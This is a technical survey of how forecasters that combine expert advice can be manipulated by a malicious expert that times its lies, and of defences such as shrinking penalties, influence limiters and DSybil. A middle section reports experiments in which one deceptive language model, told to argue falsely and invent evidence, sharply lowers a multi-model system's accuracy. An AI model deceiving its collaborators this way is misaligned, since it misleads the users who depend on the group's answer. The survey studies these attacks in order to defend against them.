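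Over 1,000 rounds, a forecaster that followed only the honest expert would have an expected total loss of 100, and the constant liar raises this to 101.26. Replacing the liar with a second, equally accurate honest expert would bring it back to 100 but no lower, because under absolute loss the expected loss of a weighted average of predictions is the same weighted average of the experts' expected losses.

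The forecaster loses far more by not having the malicious expert's help. If an expert that knew every outcome always told the truth, its weight would rise to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on after each of the honest expert's mistakes. The forecaster would lose 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on in those rounds and nothing in the others, for a total of 1.26 instead of 101.26.

### Lying after the honest expert's mistakes

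A malicious expert that sometimes tells the truth can do lasting damage. Suppose it lies whenever its weight is 1/2 and tells the truth whenever its weight is 1/3. If it lies and the honest expert is right, its weight falls to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings its weight back to 1/2. It therefore lies in the first round and then only in rounds that directly follow a mistake by the honest expert.

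The honest expert is wrong in one round out of ten, so in the long run the liar has weight 1/2 in a tenth of the rounds and 1/3 in the rest. The expected loss is 0.55 in the former and 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.067 in the latter. The average is

0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.115

per round, compared with 0.10 for the honest expert alone. Unlike the constant liar's 1.26, this extra 0.015 per round never stops accumulating.

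The malicious expert gains because it has more weight when it lies than when it tells the truth. A lie at weight 1/2 adds 1/2 to the forecaster's loss when the honest expert is right. To regain the weight it lost, the liar has to tell the truth once when the honest expert is wrong. It does so at weight 1/3, which reduces the forecaster's loss by only 1/3. Each cycle therefore leaves the forecaster 1/6 worse off.

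This liar does damage entirely through the timing of its lies. It tells the truth in nine rounds out of ten, which matches the honest expert's record, so a forecaster that compared only their success rates could not tell them apart.

### The most a liar can gain

Bayraktar and colleagues proved that, from any starting weight ρ, a policy of this kind gives a long-run loss per round of

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ))

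which is always greater than 1 − μ. They also proved that no policy can push the long-run loss above 1 − μ². In the example, these results put the best policy's loss between 0.115 and 0.19.

The proof of the upper limit treats a very long game as continuous. At this scale, the liar appears to have either all the weight or none, and the limit describes an ideal liar that has all of it when it lies and none when it tells the truth. Such a liar could lie in a tenth of the rounds, and the forecaster would lose 1 each time. In the other nine-tenths, the forecaster would rely on the honest expert and lose 0.1 on average. Its average loss over all rounds would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

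A simpler count gives the same limit and also settles the example. The forecaster's loss differs from the honest expert's only in rounds when the two experts disagree. In those rounds, a lie adds ρ to the forecaster's excess loss and a truth subtracts ρ. Nearly every drop in weight must be matched by an earlier or later rise over the same step, and each such pair adds the difference between the two weights. In the example, that difference is at most 1/6, which occurs between 1/3 and 1/2 and between 1/2 and 2/3. Unmatched drops can add at most 1.26 over the whole game.

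The number of pairs is also limited. If the liar lies in a share q of the rounds, its weight falls in a share 0.9q of all rounds and rises in a share 0.1(1 − q). Each pair needs one fall and one rise, so the smaller share limits the number of pairs. That share is greatest at q = 0.1, where both equal 0.09. The extra loss is therefore at most 0.09 × 1/6 = 0.015 per round in the long run. The simple policy of lying after the honest expert's mistakes reaches this limit, so no other policy can raise the long-run loss above 0.115 per round.

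For other values of μ, the number of pairs is at most μ(1 − μ) per round. No pair can be worth more than 1, so the long-run loss is at most 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ) = 1 − μ², which is Bayraktar and colleagues' limit. But if the experts start with equal weights, the best pair is worth only (1 − ε)/(2(1 + ε)), which is less than 1/2 for any penalty. In the example, the long-run loss would stay below 0.145 even with an extremely harsh penalty, so the general limit of 0.19 is well above what a liar could achieve.

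With a harsh penalty (ε = 0.1), the liar can raise the long-run loss to about 0.137. With a gentle one (ε = 0.9), it can reach only about 0.102, because its weight hardly changes from one step to the next. But under the gentle penalty, a constant liar keeps its influence for longer and does 6.8 units of damage in total instead of 1.26. Bayraktar and colleagues showed that making the penalty gentler as the game goes on removes the liar's lasting gain.

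The table compares the policies over 1,000 rounds of the example.

| What the other expert does | Expected total loss | Long-run loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the outcomes and always tells the truth | 1.3 | 0 |
| Is a second honest expert with accuracy 0.9 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Lies in every round | 101.3 | 0.10 |
| Lies at weight 1/2, tells the truth at 1/3 | 115.4 | 0.115 |
| Uses the best adaptive policy | Between 115.4 and 116.3 | 0.115 |

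### Working out the best policy

Etesami and colleagues showed how to calculate the best adaptive policy for a game of any given length. The method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last round. Let V(n, ρ) be the greatest total loss the liar can expect to cause with n rounds left and weight ρ. With no rounds left this is zero. Otherwise it is the larger of two numbers:

- for a lie: 1 − μ + μρ + μV(n − 1, g(ρ)) + (1 − μ)V(n − 1, ρ)
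- for the truth: (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) + (1 − μ)V(n − 1, g⁻¹(ρ)) + μV(n − 1, ρ)

With one round left, lying is best and V is 0.1 + 0.9ρ, which is 0.4 at weight ρ = 1/3, 0.55 at 1/2 and 0.7 at 2/3. With two rounds left and ρ = 1/2, lying gives 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.965 and telling the truth gives 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.615, so the liar should lie in both rounds.

A game of 1,000 rounds has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of lies and truths, far too many to check one by one. But because rises and falls in weight cancel, only 2k + 1 different weights are possible after k rounds, so the calculation involves about a million combinations of round and weight. Etesami and colleagues say it takes on the order of N³ steps for N rounds, but since each combination requires only one comparison, on the order of N² should be enough. Either way, an attacker with an ordinary computer could find the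 best policy if it knew the forecaster's rule and the honest expert's accuracy.

Truong ran this kind of calculation for 18 rounds with μ = 0.7. At every stage, the best policy was to tell the truth below a certain weight and lie above it. The threshold fell as the final round approached, because a liar with few rounds left has little time to use any weight it saves.

Truong also proved that a threshold policy is best when later losses count for less. In this version, a loss k rounds ahead counts βᵏ as much, and the penalty factor is 1/e, or about 0.37. The usual summary is that the malicious expert should tell the truth until it has enough weight, then lie.

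However, the proof covers only values of β below 1/e, and an expert that impatient has no truth-telling phase, so the theorem holds with a threshold of zero. An extra step of weight is worth at most one additional lie at that weight. Telling the truth either gains the expert a step, which takes its weight to at most eρ, or avoids losing one, which is worth at most ρ. The truth is therefore worth at most eρ one round later, and discounting by β reduces that to less than ρ, the immediate gain from lying.

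Only a more patient expert can gain from building up weight. In the example with μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the same argument shows that β has to be above about 0.91. The better evidence for a real threshold comes from Truong's 18-round calculation, which used no discounting, and from the long game above, where the liar follows a threshold policy, lying at weight 1/2 and telling the truth at 1/3. In that game, the liar returns to the truth each time its weight drops, so it never reaches a point after which it only lies.

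### Committing to a plan in advance

An attacker may have to decide its whole sequence of lies and truths before the game begins, for instance because it programs a device that it cannot reach later. Etesami and colleagues proved that such an attacker can do little better than lie every time. Over N rounds, constant lying causes a loss of at least (1 − μ)N, and the best fixed plan causes at most (1 − μ)N plus a term of order √(N log N). The best plan's advantage, as a share of the total loss, therefore shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

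An attacker with a fixed plan does badly because it cannot respond to the honest expert's mistakes. Suppose the attacker in the example schedules one lie in every ten rounds. Its weight then falls and rises equally often on average, as in the best adaptive policy, but chance soon upsets the balance. After 500 rounds, its weight will typically be six or seven steps away from 1/2, and six steps down is a weight of 1/65. At very low or very high weights, neighbouring steps differ so little that the attacker gains almost nothing from a matched rise and fall.

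Etesami and colleagues found a fixed plan, which they call the ratio policy, that collects most of the small profit available. The attacker mixes lies and truths in the proportion 1 − μ to μ for the first half of the game, then lies throughout the second half. In the example, the attacker would lie once, tell the truth nine times, and repeat this for 500 rounds before lying for the remaining 500. In simulations of short games, the ratio policy came close to the best fixed plan and sometimes matched it exactly. The best adaptive policy did more damage than either, and the gap grew with the number of rounds.

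In the paper's example, a naive liar and a sophisticated one with a fixed plan both do almost no damage beyond what the honest expert's own mistakes would have caused. The paper concludes that the multiplicative weights rule is not very robust because the naive liar can do nearly as much damage as the sophisticated one, but that seems the wrong lesson. The rule works well against a liar that ignores what happens during the game and is weak against one that reacts.

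### Why the measure of loss matters

The results so far depend on absolute loss. Logarithmic loss penalises a forecast by how little probability it gave to what happened, so a confident mistake brings a very large penalty. Truong and Kiyavash proved that under logarithmic loss the malicious expert should lie in every round, and Truong later extended the proof to any number of honest experts.

An example shows why the malicious expert no longer gains by waiting. Logarithmic loss is infinite when a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 is wrong, so suppose the experts report 0.01 and 0.99 instead. If both experts are wrong, the forecaster assigns probability 0.01 to the true outcome, and its loss is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If the malicious expert has weight 1/3 and tells the truth in that round, the loss is only 1.1. The malicious expert has then given up 3.5 units of damage to raise its weight to 1/2. Under the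 same halving rule, the extra weight allows one additional lie at weight 1/2, which adds about 0.7 to the forecaster's loss.

Squared loss also favours constant lying in Truong and Kiyavash's experiments, although it does not meet the condition under which they proved the result. In the example, a lie at weight 1/2 adds 1/4 to the forecaster's squared loss when the honest expert is right. Telling the truth at weight 1/3 when the honest expert is wrong reduces the loss by 5/9, from 1 to 4/9. The cycle that increased the forecaster's total loss under absolute loss therefore decreases it by about 0.31 under squared loss.

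This cannot hold for every penalty. If ε is below about 0.15, the liar's weight falls so far after a lie that the liar gives up little to regain it, and the cycle benefits the liar under squared loss as well.

A liar that lies only some of the time can be more dangerous than one that always lies. Under squared loss with ε = 0.5, constant lying adds only 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/25 + ..., or about 0.42 in total. Absolute loss, unlike squared loss, gives the liar a reason to behave well most of the time, and this mostly good behavior is what causes lasting damage.

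### A liar that does not know the outcome

Few real attackers know every outcome in advance. Etesami and colleagues therefore considered a malicious expert with no information about the outcomes, which may follow any pattern. They found that this expert can do no better than choose its prediction by tossing a coin in each round.

In a single round, if the expert reports 0 with probability q, the forecaster's expected loss is 1 − μ + μρ − qρ when the outcome is 0, and 1 − μ + μρ − (1 − q)ρ when it is 1. An expert that favours either report does less damage if that report is right. The expert therefore guarantees the most damage by making the two losses equal, which happens at q = 1/2. With weight 1/2 in the example, an expert that reports by tossing a fair coin causes an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for an expert that knows the outcome and lies.

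But the coin-tosser also loses weight more slowly, because half its reports are true. Over a long game in the example, it makes the forecaster's loss about 1.35 units higher than the honest expert's, slightly more than the constant liar's 1.26. Knowing the outcomes therefore helps an attacker little if it lies every time. The knowledge becomes valuable when the attacker uses it to choose which rounds to lie in, since each lie reduces its weight.

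In the published version of their paper, Etesami and colleagues describe a more cautious attacker that knows only some of the outcomes. It follows the malicious policy in the rounds whose outcomes it knows. In the others it copies the honest expert, which keeps their relative weights the same. To do this, the attacker must see the honest expert's report before sending its own, which the basic model does not allow. If the attacker knew one outcome in ten, its lasting gain would shrink to about a tenth, or 0.0015 per round in the example.

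### More than one honest expert

The attacker's best policy is harder to calculate when there are several honest experts, because the attacker has to keep track of everyone's weight. Etesami and colleagues simulated one malicious expert and four honest ones, all with equal starting weights. They compared the results with a two-expert game in which the malicious expert started with a weight of 0.2 and the honest expert had the average accuracy of the four. They used a penalty factor of 1/e and averaged the five-expert results over 100 games.

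When all four honest experts had an accuracy of 0.5, the two games produced almost the same loss. When their accuracies were 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the losses differed more. Etesami and colleagues suggest that a game with two experts is a poor approximation when the honest experts differ in accuracy. This is probably because the rule gradually moves weight towards the expert with accuracy 0.7, while the single stand-in's accuracy stays at 0.5.

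The simulation is a rather weak test because its honest experts had an accuracy of 0.5. Experts who are right half the time on yes-or-no questions provide no information, so the forecaster had little accuracy to lose. The simulation supports treating a group of equally good experts as one, but it doesn't show how well several accurate experts would protect the forecaster against a liar who times the lies well.

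### Language models that deceive their group

Some AI systems combine the answers of several language models, and researchers have begun to test what happens when one model deceives the others. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied a mixture of agents. Three models answer a question separately. Three more read those answers and write improved ones. A seventh model, the aggregator, reads the second set and writes the final answer. The title refers to the voting system Venice used to stop any one family from controlling the choice of its doge, or ruler.

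Wolf and colleagues ran one of their tests on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended questions. A judge model compares a system's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, and the system's win rate is corrected for length. Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 38.1 per cent by itself and 49.2 per cent as the aggregator of an honest group. When the researchers told one of the three models in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence, the win rate fell to 37.9 per cent, so one deceptive model among seven cancelled the whole benefit of the group.

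That deceiver was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test. In a separate series, one deceiver reduced the win rate from 48.3 to 43.8 per cent, two reduced it to 38.1 per cent and three to 24.7 per cent. A stronger deceiver did not always do more harm. Switching the same position from honest to deceptive lowered the win rate by 11.3 percentage points with the 405B model, 4.5 with the mid-sized Mixtral 8x22B and 7.0 with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Larger aggregators gave better answers overall but were no less affected by the deceiver.

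The other test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. Honest models received the correct answer and argued for it without stating it outright. Wolf and colleagues compared them with two kinds of misleading model. A "promoter" received a wrong answer as if it were correct and argued for it in good faith. An "opposer" also argued against the correct answer and could make things up. The table gives the group's accuracy with Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator. Without help, that model scored 46.2 per cent.

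| Misleading models | Position | Accuracy with promoters | Accuracy with opposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | Second layer | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | Second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| 3 | First layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| 6 | Both layers | 27.2% | 8.2% |

Only the opposers are malicious in the theory's sense. A promoter is more like a faulty sensor, and one promoter did almost no harm. The difference between the two columns therefore shows the effect of deliberate deception.

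Three opposers did much more damage in the first layer than in the second, although the aggregator reads only the second layer's answers. With the opposers in the first layer, the group scored only 23.2 per cent, even though their answers had to pass through three honest models that had the correct answer. The honest models evidently passed on much of what they had read. Opposers in the second layer could read honest answers, which made their own arguments less deceptive. When Wolf and colleagues hid those answers from them, deceivers close to the aggregator did more damage than those further away.

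The most severe result came when the passage was divided among the models so that none had all the evidence. With Mixtral as the aggregator, an honest group scored 92.8 per cent, and a single opposer reduced this to 44.3 per cent. Mixtral had scored 37.9 per cent without help.

Part of such a drop could come from losing the deceiver's share of the passage. To check, Wolf and colleagues removed both the deceiver and its share. Accuracy was 15 to 45 percentage points higher than with the deceiver left in, so the deceiver hurt the group more than losing that share of the passage did.

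*When Truth Is Distributed*, a study from August 2026, found an even sharper drop when models discuss a problem with each other instead of passing answers up to an aggregator. It gave each model only part of the evidence about a story and had the group work out a fact from it. Three language models each completed 120 stories with an honest group and 120 with a deceiver in the role that held the key evidence. Leaving out the deceiver's vote, a majority reached the truth in 72.5 per cent of the honest runs but in only 14.2 per cent of the runs with a deceiver, or 51 out of 360. About 85 per cent of the final difference had already appeared when the models first read one another's testimony. Another model with important evidence gave the same truthful testimony in both conditions, but this usually failed to correct the group.

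That comparison replaces the most important true testimony with a false one, so its result reflects both the harm of the lie and the loss of the true evidence. Wolf and colleagues' removal test suggests that the lie may account for much of the drop, but the tasks are too different for their numbers to apply here.

Honest mistakes seem to spread less easily, at least when only one model makes them. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false passages to well-meaning models before they debated factual questions in groups of three. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on 98 questions, misinforming one of the three lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. When all three had read the false passage, accuracy was 15.9 points lower than that of a single model that had not read it. A well-meaning model can drop its mistake when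 the others disagree, but a deceiver has instructions to keep arguing. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) examines the pressure that such persistent opponents put on one representative model as their number rises from zero to five.

Unlike the malicious expert, who has to choose when to lie, the deceivers in Wolf and colleagues' experiments can lie every time without losing influence, because each question stands alone and the aggregator has no record of who misled it before. A forecaster using multiplicative weights would soon give almost no weight to such a deceiver, but only if it learned the right answers afterwards, and people often consult a group of models because they have no other way to find the answer.

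## Methods that limit a dishonest source's influence

A forecaster that does learn the right answer after each round already has some protection against a malicious expert. The classical guarantee for the multiplicative weights rule holds whatever the experts do, so it limits what a liar can achieve too. With two experts and a fixed penalty factor ε,

total loss ≤ (ln(1/ε) × the honest expert's total loss + ln 2) / (1 − ε)

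The proof starts each expert at weight 1/2 and leaves out the rescaling step, so the combined weight shrinks as the experts make mistakes. If experts holding a share ℓ of the combined weight are wrong in a round, the forecaster loses ℓ and the penalty multiplies the combined weight by 1 − (1 − ε)ℓ. This factor is at most e^(−(1 − ε)ℓ), so after a total loss of L the combined weight is at most e^(−(1 − ε)L). The combined weight is also at least the honest expert's own weight, which is ½ε^H after H mistakes. Comparing these two bounds and taking logarithms gives the formula. The liar's influence is limited because it loses weight whenever it adds to the forecaster's loss, and it can't reduce the honest expert's weight.

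In the example with μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the honest expert is wrong in a tenth of the rounds, so the long-run loss is at most 0.1 × ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 0.139 per round. This is well below the general limit of 1 − μ² = 0.19 that Bayraktar and colleagues derived, but above the 0.115 that the best liar achieves. The table gives the same comparison for other penalties. Its last column shows the ln 2/(1 − ε) term, which is added to the forecaster's total loss at most once.

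| Penalty factor ε | Most a liar can cause per round | Classical limit per round | One-off cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.256 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.139 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.1002 | 0.1005 | 69 |

For the harshest penalty, the classical limit is weaker than 0.19, so neither result replaces the other. For gentle penalties, the classical limit is close to the true value, and the liar's lasting gain almost disappears. But gentle penalties also take longer to reduce a bad expert's influence, so the limit on total loss over 1,000 rounds rises from about 112 at ε = 0.9 to about 170 at ε = 0.99.

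### A penalty that shrinks over time

A forecaster that doesn't know how long the game will last can start with a harsh penalty and make it gentler. Bayraktar and colleagues use the penalty factor e^(−ηₜ) in round t, with ηₜ = √(8 ln 2/t). This is about 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in the hundredth and 0.98 in the ten-thousandth. Their proof limits the total loss over N rounds to the honest expert's loss plus

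2√(N ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8)

For 1,000 rounds, the extra term is about 37.5, so the limit is about 137.5, only slightly better than the 140 that the classical formula gives for ε = 0.5. For a million rounds, the limit is 0.1012 per round, and with more rounds it approaches 0.10, the honest expert's error rate.

The theorem behind the proof appears to concern a forecaster that recalculates each weight from the expert's whole record, applying the current penalty to every past mistake. The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies the previous weight by the new penalty, so mistakes from the early rounds permanently keep the harsh penalties of those rounds. The two methods give the same weights when the penalty is fixed, but they differ when it shrinks, and the printed version then fails.

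A liar can tell the truth for the first 81 per cent of a very long game and lie for the rest. Under the printed formula, the honest expert's early mistakes reduce its weight so much that the liar keeps nearly all the influence until the end. The forecaster then loses almost 1 in each of the last 19 per cent of rounds. This averages 0.19 per round over the whole game, which equals 1 − μ² and is worse than the loss under any fixed penalty in the table. If the forecaster instead recalculates the weights from the whole record, the same plan achieves almost nothing. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the honest expert makes about 81 mistakes in the first 810. After about 90 lies, the liar and the honest expert have each made about 90 mistakes, and the forecaster follows the honest expert for the remaining 100 rounds. Its total loss is around 90 + 10 = 100, plus a modest amount while the weights change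 over.

In *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that mirror descent, the family of methods that includes the printed formula, can suffer regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the penalty changes over time, even in prediction with expert advice. Dual averaging, the family that recalculates from the whole record, avoids this problem, and a small correction called stabilisation, also given in the paper, fixes it in mirror descent.

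Under a fixed penalty, the liar's gain keeps accumulating, but with ε = 0.9 it is at most about 5 per cent of the honest expert's own loss, and the forecaster can reduce it further by choosing a gentler penalty. Bayraktar and colleagues' conclusion that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts" is therefore mainly about penalties that are both fixed and harsh.

### When the feedback is false too

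These methods assume that the forecaster learns the true outcome. On a rating site, the outcome is itself a user's report, which an attacker may falsify. Amir, Attias and colleagues wrote *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) with content and advertising recommenders in mind, where malicious users distort the feedback but the operator cares about genuine users' experience.

In their model, each expert's true losses follow fixed odds, and Δ is the gap between the average losses of the best expert and the second best. An attacker alters the losses that the learner sees. The corruption level C adds up the largest change the attacker makes to any expert's loss in each round, so completely reversing the feedback in 50 rounds gives C = 50. Amir and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights with a shrinking penalty keeps the expected regret, measured on the true losses, to the order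 of

log(N)/Δ + C

for N experts, however long the game lasts. The learner needs to know neither C nor Δ. No method can avoid the C. If one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, an attacker can make both look perfect for C rounds, and a learner that has to guess between them will lose about C/2.

How the learner applies the penalty matters here too. Suppose Δ = 0.2 and the attacker makes the better expert look wrong and the worse one right for the first 50 rounds. The better expert is then 50 mistakes behind and catches up by 0.2 a round, so a learner that recalculates from the whole record switches back after about 250 more rounds, with a total regret of about 300 × 0.2 = 60. A learner that keeps the harsh early penalties doesn't recover until about round 1,800, with a regret of about 360. Amir and colleagues prove that regret can grow as C/Δ when the learner keeps the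 early penalties, and their simulations show the same difference between the two versions. Without corruption, the version that keeps them did slightly better in those simulations, so a designer who tested only on honest data might choose it.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a bound in which corruption adds only a term of order √(C log N / Δ), and shows that this is the best possible. Despite the apparent conflict, this bound and the C/2 argument can both hold if the learner is scored on different losses in each. Extra loss proportional to C is unavoidable only when the learner is judged on the true losses. The traders who bet on the temperature in Paris were judged on the corrupted losses, because their bets were settled on the false reading.

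The main limitation of these results is that they assume fixed odds. That assumption suits honest experts who face dishonest feedback, but not a malicious expert who chooses when to lie.

### Nasty experts

Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, in *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, drop that assumption. Their learner chooses one of K experts in each round. The true losses can follow any pattern, but the learner sees only reported losses, which may differ from the true ones by a total of at most C for each expert over the whole game. This lets the attacker corrupt more than in Amir and colleagues' model, because the limit applies to each expert separately. However, the model also requires one expert to be perfect, with a true loss of zero in every round.

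If the learner knows C, it can use a simple elimination rule:

1. Start with all K experts.
2. In each round, follow one of the remaining experts, chosen at random with equal chances.
3. Add each expert's reported loss for the round to its running total.
4. Remove every expert whose total exceeds C.

Suppose C = 5. The rule can never remove the perfect expert, because false reports can give it a total reported loss of at most 5. An expert that remains may have a true loss of up to 10, of which only 5 is reported. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the learner's expected true loss is at most (2C + 1) ln K + 2C, which is about 33 for eight experts.

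They also show that no rule can do much better than C log K. Suppose four of eight experts are wrong in each of the first five rounds, but the reports show all eight as perfect. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The reports then reveal which four were bad, but they hide the errors of two of the remaining four for the next five rounds, and then of one of the last two for five more. The learner makes 2.5 mistakes on average in each of the three stages, for a total of 7.5. The attacker stays within its budget because it hides each bad expert's errors for only five rounds.

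Multiplicative weights with a constant penalty does much worse in this setting, with a loss that grows roughly as C². The attacker first uses the perfect expert's whole budget on false complaints, which reduces its weight to almost nothing. It then works in stages, promoting one bad expert in each. False reports make that expert look right while the others accumulate losses. Once the expert has most of the weight, it is wrong for the rest of the stage, but the reports show no errors. A stage lasts C rounds and adds at least C/2 to the learner's loss. With a penalty factor of 1/e, the attacker can run about C/ln K stages before the other experts have lost as much weight as the perfect one. This attack fails against the elimination rule because complaints have no effect until their total passes C.

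The difference shows up only when there is a lot of corruption. With C and K both at 100, multiplicative weights loses about 1,090 under the attack and the elimination rule loses at most about 1,130, so these figures don't show which is better. With both at 1,000, multiplicative weights loses about 72,000 under the attack, while the elimination rule loses at most about 16,000.

The elimination rule requires the value of C, which an operator under attack rarely knows. If the operator guesses too low, the rule may eliminate the perfect expert. Multiplicative weights does not require C. Papagiannis and colleagues leave open whether every method that runs without the value of C must lose on the order of C², and whether a penalty that adapts during the game would help.

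The assumption that one expert is perfect is also strong. The results still hold if the best expert makes mistakes, provided C also covers those mistakes. In the running example, the honest expert makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, so C would have to be at least 100 even if all the feedback were true. The limit would then be about 339 mistakes, compared with about 100 from following the honest expert.

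### Making raters earn their influence

In recommender systems, an attacker can also create new accounts whenever the old ones lose influence. Choosing a different prediction formula can partly address this. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that the common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of methods they call linear is relatively robust. The alternative is to give each account influence only after it has proved useful.

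Resnick and Sami introduced the influence limiter in 2007. It limits each rater's influence separately for each person it advises. Suppose the system predicts that Alice will dislike a film, Bob's rating raises the prediction, and Alice later watches the film and likes it. Bob gets credit for the amount by which his rating reduced the error. If she dislikes it, he loses credit in the same way. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* explains that the system scales down Bob's next rating so that it can do no more harm than the credit he has earned plus a small starting allowance of c/n. An attacker with up to n accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage, no matter how many films or how few honest raters there are.

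This stops the malicious expert from using a truth that does 1/3 unit of good to make up for a lie that does 1/2 unit of damage.

The drawback is that honest newcomers' ratings count for little at first. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, a new account begins with an allowance of 0.001. A rater with little influence earns credit slowly, but more credit brings more influence, so credit grows exponentially. If a good rater's credit grew by half with each film, it would take about 17 films to reach 1. Protecting against a million accounts instead of a thousand would raise this to about 34. In general, the system discards information on the order of log(n/c) from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami proved that any equally robust system must sometimes discard that much, because a good rater and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items. Therefore, no useful recommender can keep the damage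 below a fixed limit against an unlimited number of fake accounts.

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might also use a rating to change how the system treats later ones, and Resnick and Sami say this is a greater danger in recommenders than in markets because the algorithm's response is predictable. Fake accounts can also avoid losing credit by rating a good film so badly that Alice never watches it, because she then never rates it.

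### DSybil and "enough help"

DSybil, a defence that Yu and colleagues designed for sites where every item is either good or bad, ignores negative votes. They prove that such votes cannot reduce the number of bad recommendations in this setting.

DSybil starts each account with no trust. If the people who voted for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil treats the story as safe to recommend. If no story qualifies, it recommends one at random. When the user reads a random story and likes it, the story's voters who have no trust yet share 0.5 between them, and then the trust of all its voters doubles. When the user dislikes any story, its voters lose half their trust.

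The exception is that voters gain no trust from a good story that had already reached the threshold, because Alice was getting enough help without them. Otherwise fake accounts could build up trust without helping her, by voting for stories that were obviously going to succeed.

Suppose fifty people voted for a story that DSybil picked at random. Each gets 0.01, which is doubled to 0.02, and after six more successes a voter can pass the threshold alone. If ten billion fake accounts had also voted for the story, an honest voter would get almost nothing and would need about 34 doublings. Because the number of doublings grows only logarithmically with the number of fake votes, DSybil can guarantee that the number of bad recommendations is on the order of D log M. Here M is the largest number of fake votes on any item, and D is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes cover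 a large share of the good items (60 per cent, for example). Yu and colleagues found that D is small on real sites, because a few enthusiasts vote for many items.

A test of DSybil used a year of data from Digg, with an average of 1,239 honest voters per story and up to ten billion fake ones. In the worst case, about 12 per cent of the recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6 per cent if the user had been using the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4 per cent after a month. A site could limit an attacker with a million hijacked computers to about ten billion fake voters by requiring each account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week, since those computers have about ten billion minutes in a week between them.

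Fake accounts can also "choke" honest voters, keeping them from ever gaining trust, by voting for the same good stories early enough to push those stories over the threshold. Alice still gets good stories while this lasts, but when the fake accounts start voting for bad ones, she has few trusted voters to fall back on. DSybil's guarantee accounts for this attack. DSybil is also consistent with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because the damage it allows has no fixed limit and grows with log M. It cannot help a user whose taste nobody shares.

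### Sharing experience with strangers

The methods so far protect one user at a time, so each user has to learn separately whom to trust. Users could learn much faster by pooling their experience, but a dishonest user could then mislead the others with false reports. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) presents a method for this case, where both the experts and the users who report how well the experts did may be dishonest.

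In each round, one user follows an expert, sees how well every expert did, and posts the results for others to use. A dishonest user can post anything. The algorithm makes each expert learn, separately for each user, whether to offer advice or stay silent, and an expert's weight does not change while it is silent. If a manipulator keeps posting bad results for a good expert, that expert soon stops advising the manipulator, and the manipulator's posts no longer lower its weight for other users.

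With N users, M experts and T rounds in total, the combined regret of any group of honest users is at most on the order of √(T(log M + N)). The algorithm doesn't need to know who belongs to the group, which can be a small minority. Guarding against dishonest users adds the N term, because every expert has to learn about every user.

Suppose 1,000 users, half of them honest, each make 100 decisions with a million experts to choose from. Leaving out constant factors, a user who learned alone would have a regret of about 37. If the honest users knew each other and shared everything, each would have a regret below 2. Christiano's method gives about 10. It keeps much of the benefit of sharing but fails to use much of the information from honest users. With only a few experts, its guarantee is no better than the one for learning alone.

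If all the experts predict Alice's rating of the same film, her one rating is enough to check every prediction. If each expert recommends a different film, she would have to watch them all to see how every expert did. Yu and colleagues rejected earlier methods for this reason.

### Giving self-interested experts a reason to be honest

Self-interested experts need different treatment, because a forecaster can often remove their reason to lie. Squared loss removes it if experts care about their weight before rescaling, but absolute loss rewards exaggeration. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* gives a randomised rule for absolute loss that makes honesty the best strategy and keeps the forecaster's loss to at most 2.62 times that of the best expert in the long run. It also proves that with self-interested experts, no natural rule can bring the regret per round down to zero under absolute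 loss, whether or not the rule encourages honesty, although the ordinary rule can when experts are honest.

However, an expert's influence depends on its share of the weight, and rescaling the weights into shares gives it a new reason to misreport, even under squared loss. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, by Freeman and colleagues, gives an example in which one expert thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance and all the others report 0. With three experts and a learning rate of 0.5, the first expert does best to report about 0.53. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so a more accurate report raises the first expert's share by more in that case. The gain is less than a thousandth of the total weight, but an expert could repeat it every round.

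Freeman and colleagues remove the temptation with an update that needs no rescaling:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

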